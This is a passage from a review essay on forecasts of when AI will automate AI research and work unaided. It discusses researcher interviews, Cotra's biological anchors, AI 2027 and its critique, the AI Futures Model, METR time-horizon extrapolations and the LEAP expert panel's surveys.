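Interviews can reveal the reasons behind such answers. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies (defined in the study as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), and four had worked at one before. Nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviews were about whether AI would take over AI research, so they mainly concern AI's ability to work unaided.

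Seventeen of the 25 described much the same path, in which AI first makes programmers faster, then handles parts of a research project while people choose the direction, and finally runs the whole research cycle itself. A researcher at one of the companies reasoned that a model very good at coding is already most of the way to being good at machine-learning research.

A professor in China expected companies to remove people from the process once people became its slowest part, which is the same economic argument Gwern makes. The professor was predicting how much companies would let AI do without people. That doesn't imply the AI would choose its own goals, since a company could hand an entire research programme over to it and still decide what the programme is for.

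The interviewees disagreed about whether the path is clear. Researchers at the frontier companies mostly thought that steady improvements would be enough. Academics were more divided, and several saw major obstacles that would require new ideas. But one of the most confident descriptions of a clear path came from a professor, who saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work. Claude sorted the interviews into these positions, and one researcher developed the other categories alone, so the exact number of people holding each position is uncertain.

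Fifteen interviewees, from both sides, distinguished between carrying out research and deciding what research to do, and they often expected deciding to be harder. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since a model can produce plenty of ideas. A doctoral student argued that a few research ideas are extremely valuable but most are mediocre, and that a trained model tends to reproduce what is typical in its data. Experts with decades of experience also struggle to recognise valuable ideas in advance.

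Events since then partly support both sides. One company researcher planned on METR's time horizons doubling every four months, and guessed that 40 hours was five doublings away, which would put it in about spring 2027. Horizons rose from 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026. That is close to one doubling every four months, although METR changed the tasks in between. OpenAI's automated "research intern", announced in September 2026, also works much like the middle stage of the path.

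The sceptics can cite Kirgis's experiment, in which agents managed all the engineering but tested their ideas badly. This looks a lot like the gap the interviewees described between carrying out research and judging it. The remaining disagreement is whether more training of the current kind will close that gap. The company researcher's time-horizon forecast can't settle this, because METR's horizons come mostly from tasks whose answers a program can check.

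### Why researchers at frontier companies are more confident

Some interviewees thought that people at the frontier companies are more confident because they see more. One former employee said that employees had watched capabilities grow for years and had seen earlier arguments about the limits of AI proved false. They can also use models before the public does. Of the 20 interviewees with a clear opinion, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research to themselves, which would increase the difference in access.

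Access to unreleased models probably explains part of the difference between the academics and the company researchers, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Researchers who had left the frontier companies had also seen unreleased models, yet they had mixed views about how clear the path was. However, there were only four of them, and some may have left because of their doubts. A better test would be to interview the same academics again, now that the public can use models far stronger than anything the companies had in 2025. If access was the main cause, the academics' views should have moved most of the way towards those of the company researchers.

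Selection would produce the same difference even if researchers learned nothing from working at the companies. Interviewees there said that "deep believers" often leave academia to join them. If so, many company researchers were already confident when they arrived, and more of the doubters stayed at universities. Surveying researchers when they join a company and again two years later would help to separate selection from the effect of access.

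Incentives affect both groups. Sceptical interviewees said that the companies depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adds that the firms investing the most are often those with the boldest forecasts, so their spending isn't independent evidence that the forecasts are right. Academics have reasons to sound doubtful. One professor said scepticism is part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. Another academic said that anyone who raises the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Interviewees at the companies said their leaders encouraged such discussions.

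These incentives may affect what people are willing to say more than what they believe. Anonymous surveys should reduce this effect, and they show a much smaller divide between industry and academia. In Field's survey, people in industry were no more confident than academics that existing methods can produce AGI, although only about 14 of them answered. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers at firms were somewhat more likely than others to name hype as their main worry about AI (7% vs. 4%), and also more likely to think the public worries too much about AI's risks.

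The likely reason is that most people in industry don't work at a frontier company. A machine-learning engineer at a bank or a carmaker has no early access to the strongest models and little to gain from telling investors that AGI is close. In the interviews, most people from nonprofits and non-frontier companies also saw major obstacles, as did many academics. The divide seems to be more between a few frontier companies and nearly everyone else than between companies and universities, so a survey that puts all of industry in one category will mostly miss it.

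Differing definitions must also account for some of the disagreement. Some people in these surveys were thinking of AI that outdoes the best scientists, others of AI that does AI research, and others of whatever AGI meant to them. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* concludes that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still often reach very different conclusions. That is a judgment rather than a measurement, but the interviews offer some support for it. All 25 interviewees received the same definitions of the main terms and still disagreed about whether the path was clear.

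## Forecasting models and what they assume about autonomy

Forecasting models require more specific assumptions than interviews, in which researchers can say the path to automated research is clear without saying how each part of it will go. A model can't produce a date until every assumption has a number. Most models start with computing power, which grows fairly predictably, and estimate when AI will no longer need people for some kind of work. These estimates depend on an assumption about how capability leads to the ability to work unaided, and there is little data to base that assumption on.

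### Biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when developers could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), a model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much computing power that would take, so Cotra used the human brain as a guide. On her central estimates, the model would have about 300 trillion parameters and perform 10¹⁶ operations per "subjective second", the time in which it processes as much as a person does in one second. The computation needed to train it is then

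operations per subjective second × horizon length × number of training examples

The horizon length is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. It is about a second for predicting the next word, but might be a year for running a company, since a bad decision can look fine for months. METR's time horizon instead measures the length of task that a finished model can complete.

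Cotra's rule for the number of examples (1,700 times the number of parameters to the power 0.8) gives about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ for a model of this size. If each example takes one subjective second, training takes about 7 × 10³⁰ operations. Hour-long examples raise that to 2 × 10³⁴, and year-long ones to 2 × 10³⁸. The forecast links capability to autonomy through this choice of example length. Choosing a short length means assuming that a large enough model can learn to do long jobs from short exercises, while choosing a long length means assuming that it has to practise on long ones.

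Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and divided her forecast among three ranges. The computation and weights below come from Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a summary of her report.

| Horizon length | Range | Operations needed (median) | Weight | Delay compared with short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% | None |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | About 6 years |
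| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% | About 13 years |

The delays follow from Cotra's assumptions about growth after 2025. She expected spending on the largest training run to double every two years, the price of computing to halve every two and a half, and the efficiency of algorithms to double every two to three. Together, these multiply the effective computing power available for a training run by about 2.5 each year, so a 300-fold increase takes around six years. The delays in her model are somewhat longer because she capped spending at 1% of the largest country's GDP and expected prices to eventually stop falling.

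The other 35% of the weight went to different comparisons, such as all the computation that animals' nervous systems have performed since neurons evolved, and to the possibility that every estimate was too low. The complete model gave an 8% chance of TAI before 2030 and a median date of 2052.

Cotra's case for long horizons was that an AI able to replace almost any worker would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, and training methods were nowhere near that. GPT-3 had processed as much text as a person could read in 3,000 years, but was still far less useful than a person in almost any job involving language. Cotra suspected that evolution had tuned how animals learn over generations lasting months or years, so training an AI to learn well might require feedback over similar periods.

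She also gave reasons to expect shorter horizons. Parents praise a child for brushing their teeth without waiting decades to see whether it helped, and human graders can likewise reward a step that will probably help later. The part of a task with slow feedback may also be very simple. Suppose a robot must learn to control a complicated body and then discover that walking left for 10,000 steps earns a reward. It needs many examples with quick feedback to learn to walk, but very few to learn to keep going left. If one example in 10,000 concerned the direction and the rest gave feedback after a single step, the average horizon would be about two steps.

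### Why the date moved

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She now thought the first such AI might only need to automate most of AI research, because the resulting systems could then automate everything else. Coding models trained on short tasks might automate that research without learning new skills as efficiently as people do. In this scenario, autonomy in AI research would come first and lead to more general autonomy.

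By 2026 the original date looked much too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes the error to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, which she had researched least. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but they improved by about 200%. The horizon length was probably not the cause. Including growth in computing power, effective compute rose 10.7-fold a year. At that rate, a 300-fold increase takes less than two and a half years, so choosing a medium horizon instead of a short one matters much less than it did in 2020.

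The essay also describes a correction to Tom Davidson's later version of the model, in which AI speeds up its own development. Davidson's version originally gave 2043, but John Crox put in measured growth rates and got 2030. This makes the framework look much better, but it doesn't test its assumptions about autonomy. Crox changed how quickly developers reach a given amount of effective compute, and kept the assumption that enough compute produces an AI able to do the work.

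Astral Codex Ten goes too far in treating METR's results as evidence against the shortest training horizons. METR measures the tasks that models complete, and a model trained mostly on short tasks could still complete long ones. Much of training is still next-word prediction, which has a horizon of about a second.

### AI 2027 and titotal's critique

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a detailed scenario in which AI automates programming, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario.

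The scenario's first milestone is a "superhuman coder", an AI that can fully automate research engineering. According to a commenter on the newsletter Interconnects, the next step is the claim that people without AI help would then need perhaps five years to automate the rest of AI research. In the scenario they have a great deal of AI help, so it takes months.

One version of the timelines model estimated when a superhuman coder would arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizons until they were long enough. Its two main kinds of growth were exponential, where every doubling takes the same time, and "superexponential", where each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. One argument for superexponential growth is that an AI able to run a project for a year may need few new skills to run one for two years.

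The pseudonymous physicist titotal published a long critique in June 2025, much of it about this curve. If the first doubling takes *T* months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

*T* + 0.9*T* + 0.81*T* + … = 10*T*

On the superexponential curve, with a first doubling of five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whatever its starting length. An AI that starts with a one-hour horizon reaches 2,000 hours in about 34 months, and one that starts at one minute takes about 42. With a constant doubling time, the first would take 55 months and the second 84. A sixtyfold difference in starting horizon therefore changes the date by about seven months on the superexponential curve and 29 months with constant doubling. titotal objected that the authors had little evidence for the superexponential curve, and that it made the forecast depend very little on current AI ability.

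Eli Lifland, who worked on the model, had put the chance of superexponential growth at 45%, before counting any help from AI with research. He replied that such growth was plausible and that even a "least bad" model is worth publishing, because it shows readers where a forecast comes from and gives them something to improve. That is a good reason to publish the model, but it adds no evidence for the curve. Lifland didn't fully trust the output either, and chose 2030 for a superhuman coder instead of the model's December 2028 to allow for mistakes he hadn't found. The group had also mostly finished writing the scenario before METR published its graph, so the extrapolation can't have been the main reason for their views.

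### The AI Futures Model

The group's next attempt, the AI Futures Model, predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive. An AI meets this definition if the leading company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The company doesn't have to actually fire anyone.

In the original version, a forecaster chose the time horizon that an automated coder would need. The model then calculated how much effective compute that horizon required and when a company would have it. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months. He had cut the required horizon, at 80% success, from three years to one, and shortened the expected doubling time from 5.5 months to four. The first change alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months of progress. Nobody can yet measure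 how long a horizon an AI needs before a company can do without its engineers, although METR can measure how fast horizons grow.

In the August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call this a huge weakness and doubt that any finite horizon would necessarily be enough. They add two other ways to set the requirement. Their favourite is coding uplift, or how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. They assume that the gain (uplift minus one) grows exponentially until it reaches the level of an automated coder.

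Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, then has to rise from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. Estimates of present uplift vary widely. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in April 2026, but they may well have overestimated. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 moves the date to May 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to September 2027.

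Uplift measures people and AI working together, so the model assumes that AI becomes independent once it helps people enough. Amdahl's law partly supports this, because if engineers become 20 times faster, their own part of the work can take at most 5% of the time the whole job used to take. But that 5% may include deciding what to build and noticing that the AI has misunderstood, which could be the hardest parts to hand over. Halstead raises the related possibility that judgement and alignment improve more slowly than technical skill and hold back the whole trend.

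The other new method uses revenue. The leading developer's annual revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The forecasters extrapolate this trend and guess how much a company would be earning when it first built an automated coder. Revenue partly reflects how much of their work customers let AI do, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power the company sets aside for customers.

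All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which he found somewhat reassuring. But the methods aren't fully independent, because the same person estimated the inputs for each, and the authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen values that fit their existing views. In August, their overall medians for an automated coder were November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). Lifland's 90% date was October 2070. All of these dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically possible and that no government or company decides to slow it down.

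### The November update

Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues brought their forecasts forward because of METR's report on Anthropic. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that METR spent 11 weeks studying the company's data and interviewing its staff. An internal index of model performance had been rising by about 15 points a year, but from October 2025 it rose by about 29 points a year, or 1.9 times as fast. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the extra speed. The forecasters used this guess to calculate that progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's contribution, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.

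Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect this large by November. The group therefore ran the model again and kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure. They also tried several simpler extrapolations. The target this time was a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

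| Method | Superhuman AI researcher by |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Recent trend in "research taste" | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Trend in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

All the authors concluded that this milestone would probably come in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

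"Research taste" is the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. Many of the researchers Field interviewed expected AI to acquire it late, and Kirgis's agents lacked it. The extrapolation assumes that research taste will keep improving at the recent rate. This assumption is more directly about autonomy than a required time horizon is, but taste is harder to measure than the length of a task.

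The figure of 1.7 is also quite uncertain. 凤凰网 reports that METR's estimates of how much progress had sped up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how hard the tests were assumed to be. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed in each case, AI alone sped up progress by about 1.1 to 2.5 times. Most of the tests in the index also have clear goals and checkable results, so the figure may not apply to work that is hard to judge.

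In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) disagrees with the forecast built on METR's findings, though he had largely confirmed the findings themselves in an earlier article. He argues that more computing power for experiments probably explains part of the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but companies also use computing power to test ideas before they train their main models. If computing power for these experiments grew faster, AI's own contribution may be smaller than the figure of 1.7 suggests.

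His more important objection is that METR's report covers only AI research. Someone who thinks an AI needs data from hospitals, factories or law firms to match the experts there can accept everything in the report and still expect the rest of white-collar work to take much longer. A superhuman researcher might find ways to learn from less data, but the report contains no evidence about that. The forecast for AI research therefore seems better supported than the one for all white-collar work.

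### From a day to a month

A simple extrapolation of time horizons shows how much these choices matter. In November 2026, the best public models METR had measured had a horizon of up to 27 hours at 50% success. From 27 hours, it would take 2.6 doublings to reach a working month (about 167 hours) and 6.2 to reach a working year (2,000 hours). The last two columns use METR's recent doubling time and the older one.

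| Length of task | Success rate | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 50% | 2.6 | 9 months | 18 months |
| One year | 50% | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |
| One month | 80% | 4.6 | 17 months | 32 months |
| One year | 80% | 8.2 | 30 months | 57 months |

At 50% success, month-long tasks would arrive between August 2027 and May 2028, but a company that gave an agent a month of work would lose that month half the time. The rows for 80% success assume that the horizon is still about a quarter as long as at 50%, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so month-long tasks take two more doublings to reach. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) made a similar calculation with a doubling time of 170 days and put month-long tasks at 80% success about four years away. The trend has been faster since then,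 which brings that date forward by up to about a year.

The kind of task matters even more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy to check than on METR's tasks, and possibly more than 100 times longer. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, or 16 months of progress even at the faster rate. Agents may therefore already complete some month-long programming projects. By the same reasoning, horizons on tasks without checkable answers could be years behind those in the table, but nobody has measured them well enough to say how many.

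Computing power could also become harder to add. If Whitfill's power law holds, halving the growth of computing power would lengthen the doubling time from 3.6 months to about seven, so the last column roughly shows what would happen if spending slowed soon. AI that speeds up research would instead shorten the doubling time. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, the year-long horizon would arrive after about 17 months instead of 22. The month-long horizon would arrive less than a month sooner, so the dispute over superexponential growth hardly affects it.

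### When adoption is the slow step

People may not let an agent work unsupervised for a month even if it has a time horizon of a month. Narayanan and Kapoor forecast that such permission will take decades in most of the economy, so longer time horizons alone can't refute their forecast.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review by the American research organisation RAND, separates forecasts of capability, deployment and wider changes to society. Language models wrote most of the first draft, which RAND's researchers directed, checked and revised. In early 2026, prediction markets and models based on computing power both had central estimates for AGI in the 2030s, compared with 2047 in the latest large survey of researchers. RAND defines AGI mainly by how well a system performs tasks, and explicitly not by whether it pursues goals autonomously.

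The survey asked only when full automation of labour would be feasible, so the 69 years between its 2047 and 2116 dates are not an estimate of how long adoption takes. RAND's review, however, interprets the 2116 date for full automation as depending on economic deployment as well as capability.

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in who must approve the use of AI. In the AI Futures Model, the first organisation to rely on AI is the company that built it. That company can test the system every day, undo most mistakes in its code, and hand over research without the regulatory approval a hospital would need. An AI company could quite possibly automate its programming in 2028, and most hospitals could still have people approving every treatment in 2045. The two sides disagree about what happens in between. Kokotajlo's group expects automated research to soon produce AI that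 beats experts almost everywhere, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect each industry to need its own slow process of testing and reorganisation.

Regulation could slow the first stage too. Epoch AI notes that Cotra thought her model overestimated the near-term chance of TAI, partly because it left out obstacles like this. The AI Futures Project deals with the problem by forecasting only what happens if nobody deliberately slows down. That makes the technical assumptions easier to compare, but a reader who wants to know what will happen has to add an estimate of the delay.

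RAND's review recommends that governments plan for several possible futures and decide in advance what evidence would change their plans. One example it gives is AI completing multi-week software projects without help, which would call for revising the assumptions behind later forecasts. The best models METR has tested would reach two working weeks, or 80 hours, in about six months at the recent rate of progress or 11 months at the older rate. RAND also recommends that independent researchers test how much each influential model depends on its main assumptions, as titotal did for AI 2027.

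None of these models has a variable for whether an AI has goals of its own. Kokotajlo and colleagues studied the goals of future agents separately, and their timelines model would give the same dates for an AI with no goals. In the table below, "route to autonomy" therefore means how an AI comes to work unaided, except in the last row, where it means permission to act.

| Model | Assumed route to autonomy | Result |
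|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors, 2020 | Enough training compute, with more needed if the model must practise on long tasks | Median of 2052 for transformative AI |
| Cotra's 2022 revision | Coding models trained on short tasks automate AI research first | 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050 |
| Davidson's version, with Crox's corrections | Enough effective compute, with AI speeding up its own development | 2030 |
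| AI 2027 | Time horizons grow until AI can do all research engineering | 2027 as the most likely year, with later medians |
| AI Futures Model, August 2026 | Time horizons, coding uplift or revenue reach the level of an automated coder | Medians from November 2027 to January 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI's research judgement and its effect on progress keep growing | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 |
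| Time-horizon extrapolation | The length of tasks keeps doubling at a steady rate | Month-long tasks at 50% success between August 2027 and May 2028 |
| AI as normal technology | Organisations and regulators gradually let capable systems act | Decades for most of the economy |

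## Expert panels, and how forecasts have fared

Most forecasting models depend on numbers that a few people choose. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, instead asks several hundred people questions about AI and checks their answers once the outcomes are known. Its main project on AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025. "Longitudinal" means that the same people answer repeatedly, so the results change mostly because people have changed their minds.

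### How the panel works

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts had completed at least one survey by late 2025. They included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for people governments would be most likely to consult, such as highly cited authors, contributors to large models and staff at think tanks like Brookings and RAND. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions.

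People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI, made up 14% of those invited to the panel but 28% of those who took part, while the share from top AI developers fell from 18% to 8%. When FRI gives more weight to answers from under-represented groups, the results barely change. It also found little difference between its four kinds of expert. But only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the panel's results could easily fail to reflect the unusual confidence that Field and colleagues found at frontier companies.

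Each survey, or "wave", has five or six questions. The median expert spends 44 minutes on each wave, and the median superforecaster spends 90. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, and FRI adds prizes for accuracy under a proper scoring rule, which rewards people for stating what they believe. One such rule, the Brier score, penalises a forecast by the square of its distance from the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely minimises their expected penalty by reporting 70%, which gives 0.21, compared with 0.25 for reporting 50% and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

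FRI also asks panellists for written reasons and gives prizes for the best ones. The reasons matter because people can give the same number for different reasons. When FRI asked whether AI would help solve one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, for example, some panellists gave low answers because they thought the problems were beyond AI, and others because they thought the prize committee would take years to accept a solution. If AI later helped solve one of these problems, that would refute only the first group.

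### Expected limitations in 2030

In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which ran from August to September, FRI named seven possible weaknesses of AI. It asked what percentage of the panel's experts would agree, at the end of 2030, that each was a serious limitation of the best systems.

| Limitation | Median expert's forecast of the share who will agree | Middle half of experts' forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognition | 55% | 30–70% |
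| Embodiment (robotics) | 50% | 30–75% |
| Generalisation | 50% | 25–60% |
| Hallucination | 35% | 20–60% |
| Shallow reasoning | 30% | 20–57% |
| Collaboration between systems | 30% | 10–40% |
| Long-term memory | 20% | 10–40% |

Metacognition is a system's knowledge of its own knowledge. Panellists said that models can't reliably tell when they are wrong, hand a problem to someone else when they should, or guide themselves through learning a new skill. FRI grouped metacognition with continual learning, which Patel considers the main thing missing from today's AI. An agent that works alone for a month needs metacognition badly, because nobody is there to point out its mistakes. It also needs memory, a problem most panellists expected developers to solve, though they disagreed about when.

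The panellists' written reasons split in the same way as the wider debate about scaling. Those who expected few limitations to remain tended to think that more computing power, parameters and data would overcome the limitations in reasoning, memory and even embodiment. Those who expected many to remain often said the limitations were connected and that "we need entirely new architectures". One wrote of metacognition, "I don't know how to solve this with RL."

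FRI describes these groups with words like "many" and "several" and doesn't count them, so the reasons show what the two sides think but not which is larger. The figures in the table don't show this either, because a panellist could trust scaling completely and still forecast 50% for embodiment if they expected robots to take longer than software.

The figures are also easy to misread. Strictly, LEAP's 20% figure for memory is a forecast that one expert in five will consider memory a serious limitation. LEAP's own summary makes it look like a one-in-five chance by saying that memory is "not likely" to be judged a serious limitation.

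### A share of panellists is not a probability

The same confusion affected one of the panel's most widely quoted results. In the first wave, FRI described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take up to five days, and executives can hand whole projects to agents for several days. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms every freelance programmer and does years of research in months or less, while people mostly set the "high-level vision". FRI told panellists to consider what AI could do, whether or not anyone allowed it.

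FRI then asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario in 2030 as the best match for AI's progress. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. In the first version of their paper, Murphy and colleagues reported this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match that scenario.

titotal, who had also criticised the AI 2027 model, explained why these are different quantities. If a forecaster thinks rapid progress has probability *r*, that a share *a* of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens, and that a share *b* will choose it anyway if it doesn't, the share to expect is

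*r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b*

Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of panellists to recognise it and 20% to see it where it hasn't happened. The expected share is then 36%. Working backwards from an answer of 23%, the forecaster's actual belief could be almost anything fairly low:

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing it if progress isn't rapid | Belief behind an answer of 23% |
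|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 60% | 0% | 38% |

Few panellists are likely to have done this calculation. The question's description is more than three pages long, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. titotal's conclusion that nobody can be sure which question people were answering seems right. Some probably gave their own probability of rapid progress, in which case the original report described their answers correctly by accident.

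FRI accepted the criticism and corrected the sentence, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the panel, FRI made the same change there. But it defended the question itself, arguing that people in 2030 may still disagree about how fast progress has been, and that a panel vote would settle the answer so that forecasts could be scored. It also pointed out that the paper's main findings don't depend on this question. titotal agreed on both points, but suggested also asking people directly for their own probability, even though nobody could score it.

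Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, raised another problem in the comments on titotal's post. Even the slow scenario has household robots making coffee and loading dishwashers by 2030, so a panellist who expected less had no scenario to choose. Bouchard put the chance of everything in the slow scenario happening at well under one in a thousand. The software part of the scenario now looks too cautious, since agents often finish day-long tasks. FRI made the scenario hard to judge by combining software and robotics, which are separate matters.

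The problem isn't confined to one wave. In February 2026 FRI published a survey about when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting. Good Judgment, the company that recruits superforecasters, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that FRI's short summary lacked the nuance of the full report. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but it is sensible to check the wording of a LEAP question before quoting a number from it.

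### AGI and eight-hour tasks

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked about AGI in the eighth wave of its survey, in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gives an 80% chance that more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance and a median date of 2047.

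This time FRI asked for a probability. The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance of no agreement this century. For the median expert to see an even chance of AGI overall, the date must cover 62.5% of the remaining 80%, which puts it somewhere in the late 2050s. That is later than the 2047 in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, although AI Impacts also asked about physical tasks. LEAP's many economists and policy researchers may be more cautious than AI researchers, and some panellists may expect AGI to exist for years before most of their colleagues agree that it does.

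The definition requires high performance at work but sets no limit on how much supervision the system may have. It also exempts 10% of the tasks in each occupation, and those tasks could include deciding what needs doing.

The time-horizon questions come closer to measuring the ability to work unaided. FRI asked when a model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. FRI also asked how long the longest 80% time horizon would be by the end of 2026. The longest so far was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

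The increase in these answers from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December is about 1.2 doublings, or one every seven months, which is METR's original trend. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes another 1.2 doublings, but the median expert allowed three or four years for them. Medians from separate questions don't have to be consistent, and perhaps no expert holds exactly this view. But experts seem to have extended the trend for the near future and then assumed that it would slow sharply, without giving a date or cause that a reader could check.

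FRI also repeated a first-wave question that asked panellists to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a scale of earlier technologies, with electricity at level 8 and the Industrial Revolution at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Panellists raised their expectations only a little during a period when time horizons grew several times longer.

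The next two waves covered AI's risks and benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from May and June, the median expert gives a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government stopped foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, but the institute didn't count this because the models were already out. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the institute's report on the tenth wave in June and July, gives forecasts for slow and rapid progress. If progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% recently. Neither wave included a question on whether capable systems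 would act with less supervision.

### A pilot in which two groups converged

An expert panel can record a disagreement for years without finding out what would end it. In 2025, METR and FRI ran a small pilot to try to find out, with eight people experienced in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. They asked participants how likely it was that AI progress would speed up threefold before 2029, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

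The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. METR then asked both groups to suppose that tests had shown AI outperforming human researchers on month-long, open-ended research projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%. The experts had presumably expected AI to reach that level anyway, or thought that other obstacles would remain.

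METR also asked both groups what they would think if AI beat human performance on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take people about a day. Neither group found this very informative, because many already expected it by 2027. Both groups therefore seem to regard success at month-long, open-ended work as a better sign that AI will soon automate research than success at day-long tasks.

The superforecasters and experts disagreed about what would follow. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling of the world's energy consumption in a single year. The superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% for every event, while the experts' was above 18%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they supposed that progress had sped up threefold, or even tenfold, but the gap remained. The experts generally took such a speed-up to mean that AGI had arrived. Many superforecasters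 didn't, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst effects.

With 18 people, one or two different answers could move these medians a lot, and METR calls the results only suggestive. METR now estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, while the agents in Kirgis's experiment failed at open-ended research after six days. So, unlike in the pilot, some acceleration came before the ability that persuaded the superforecasters, although METR measured it at one company and with a different metric.

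### Forecasts for 2025

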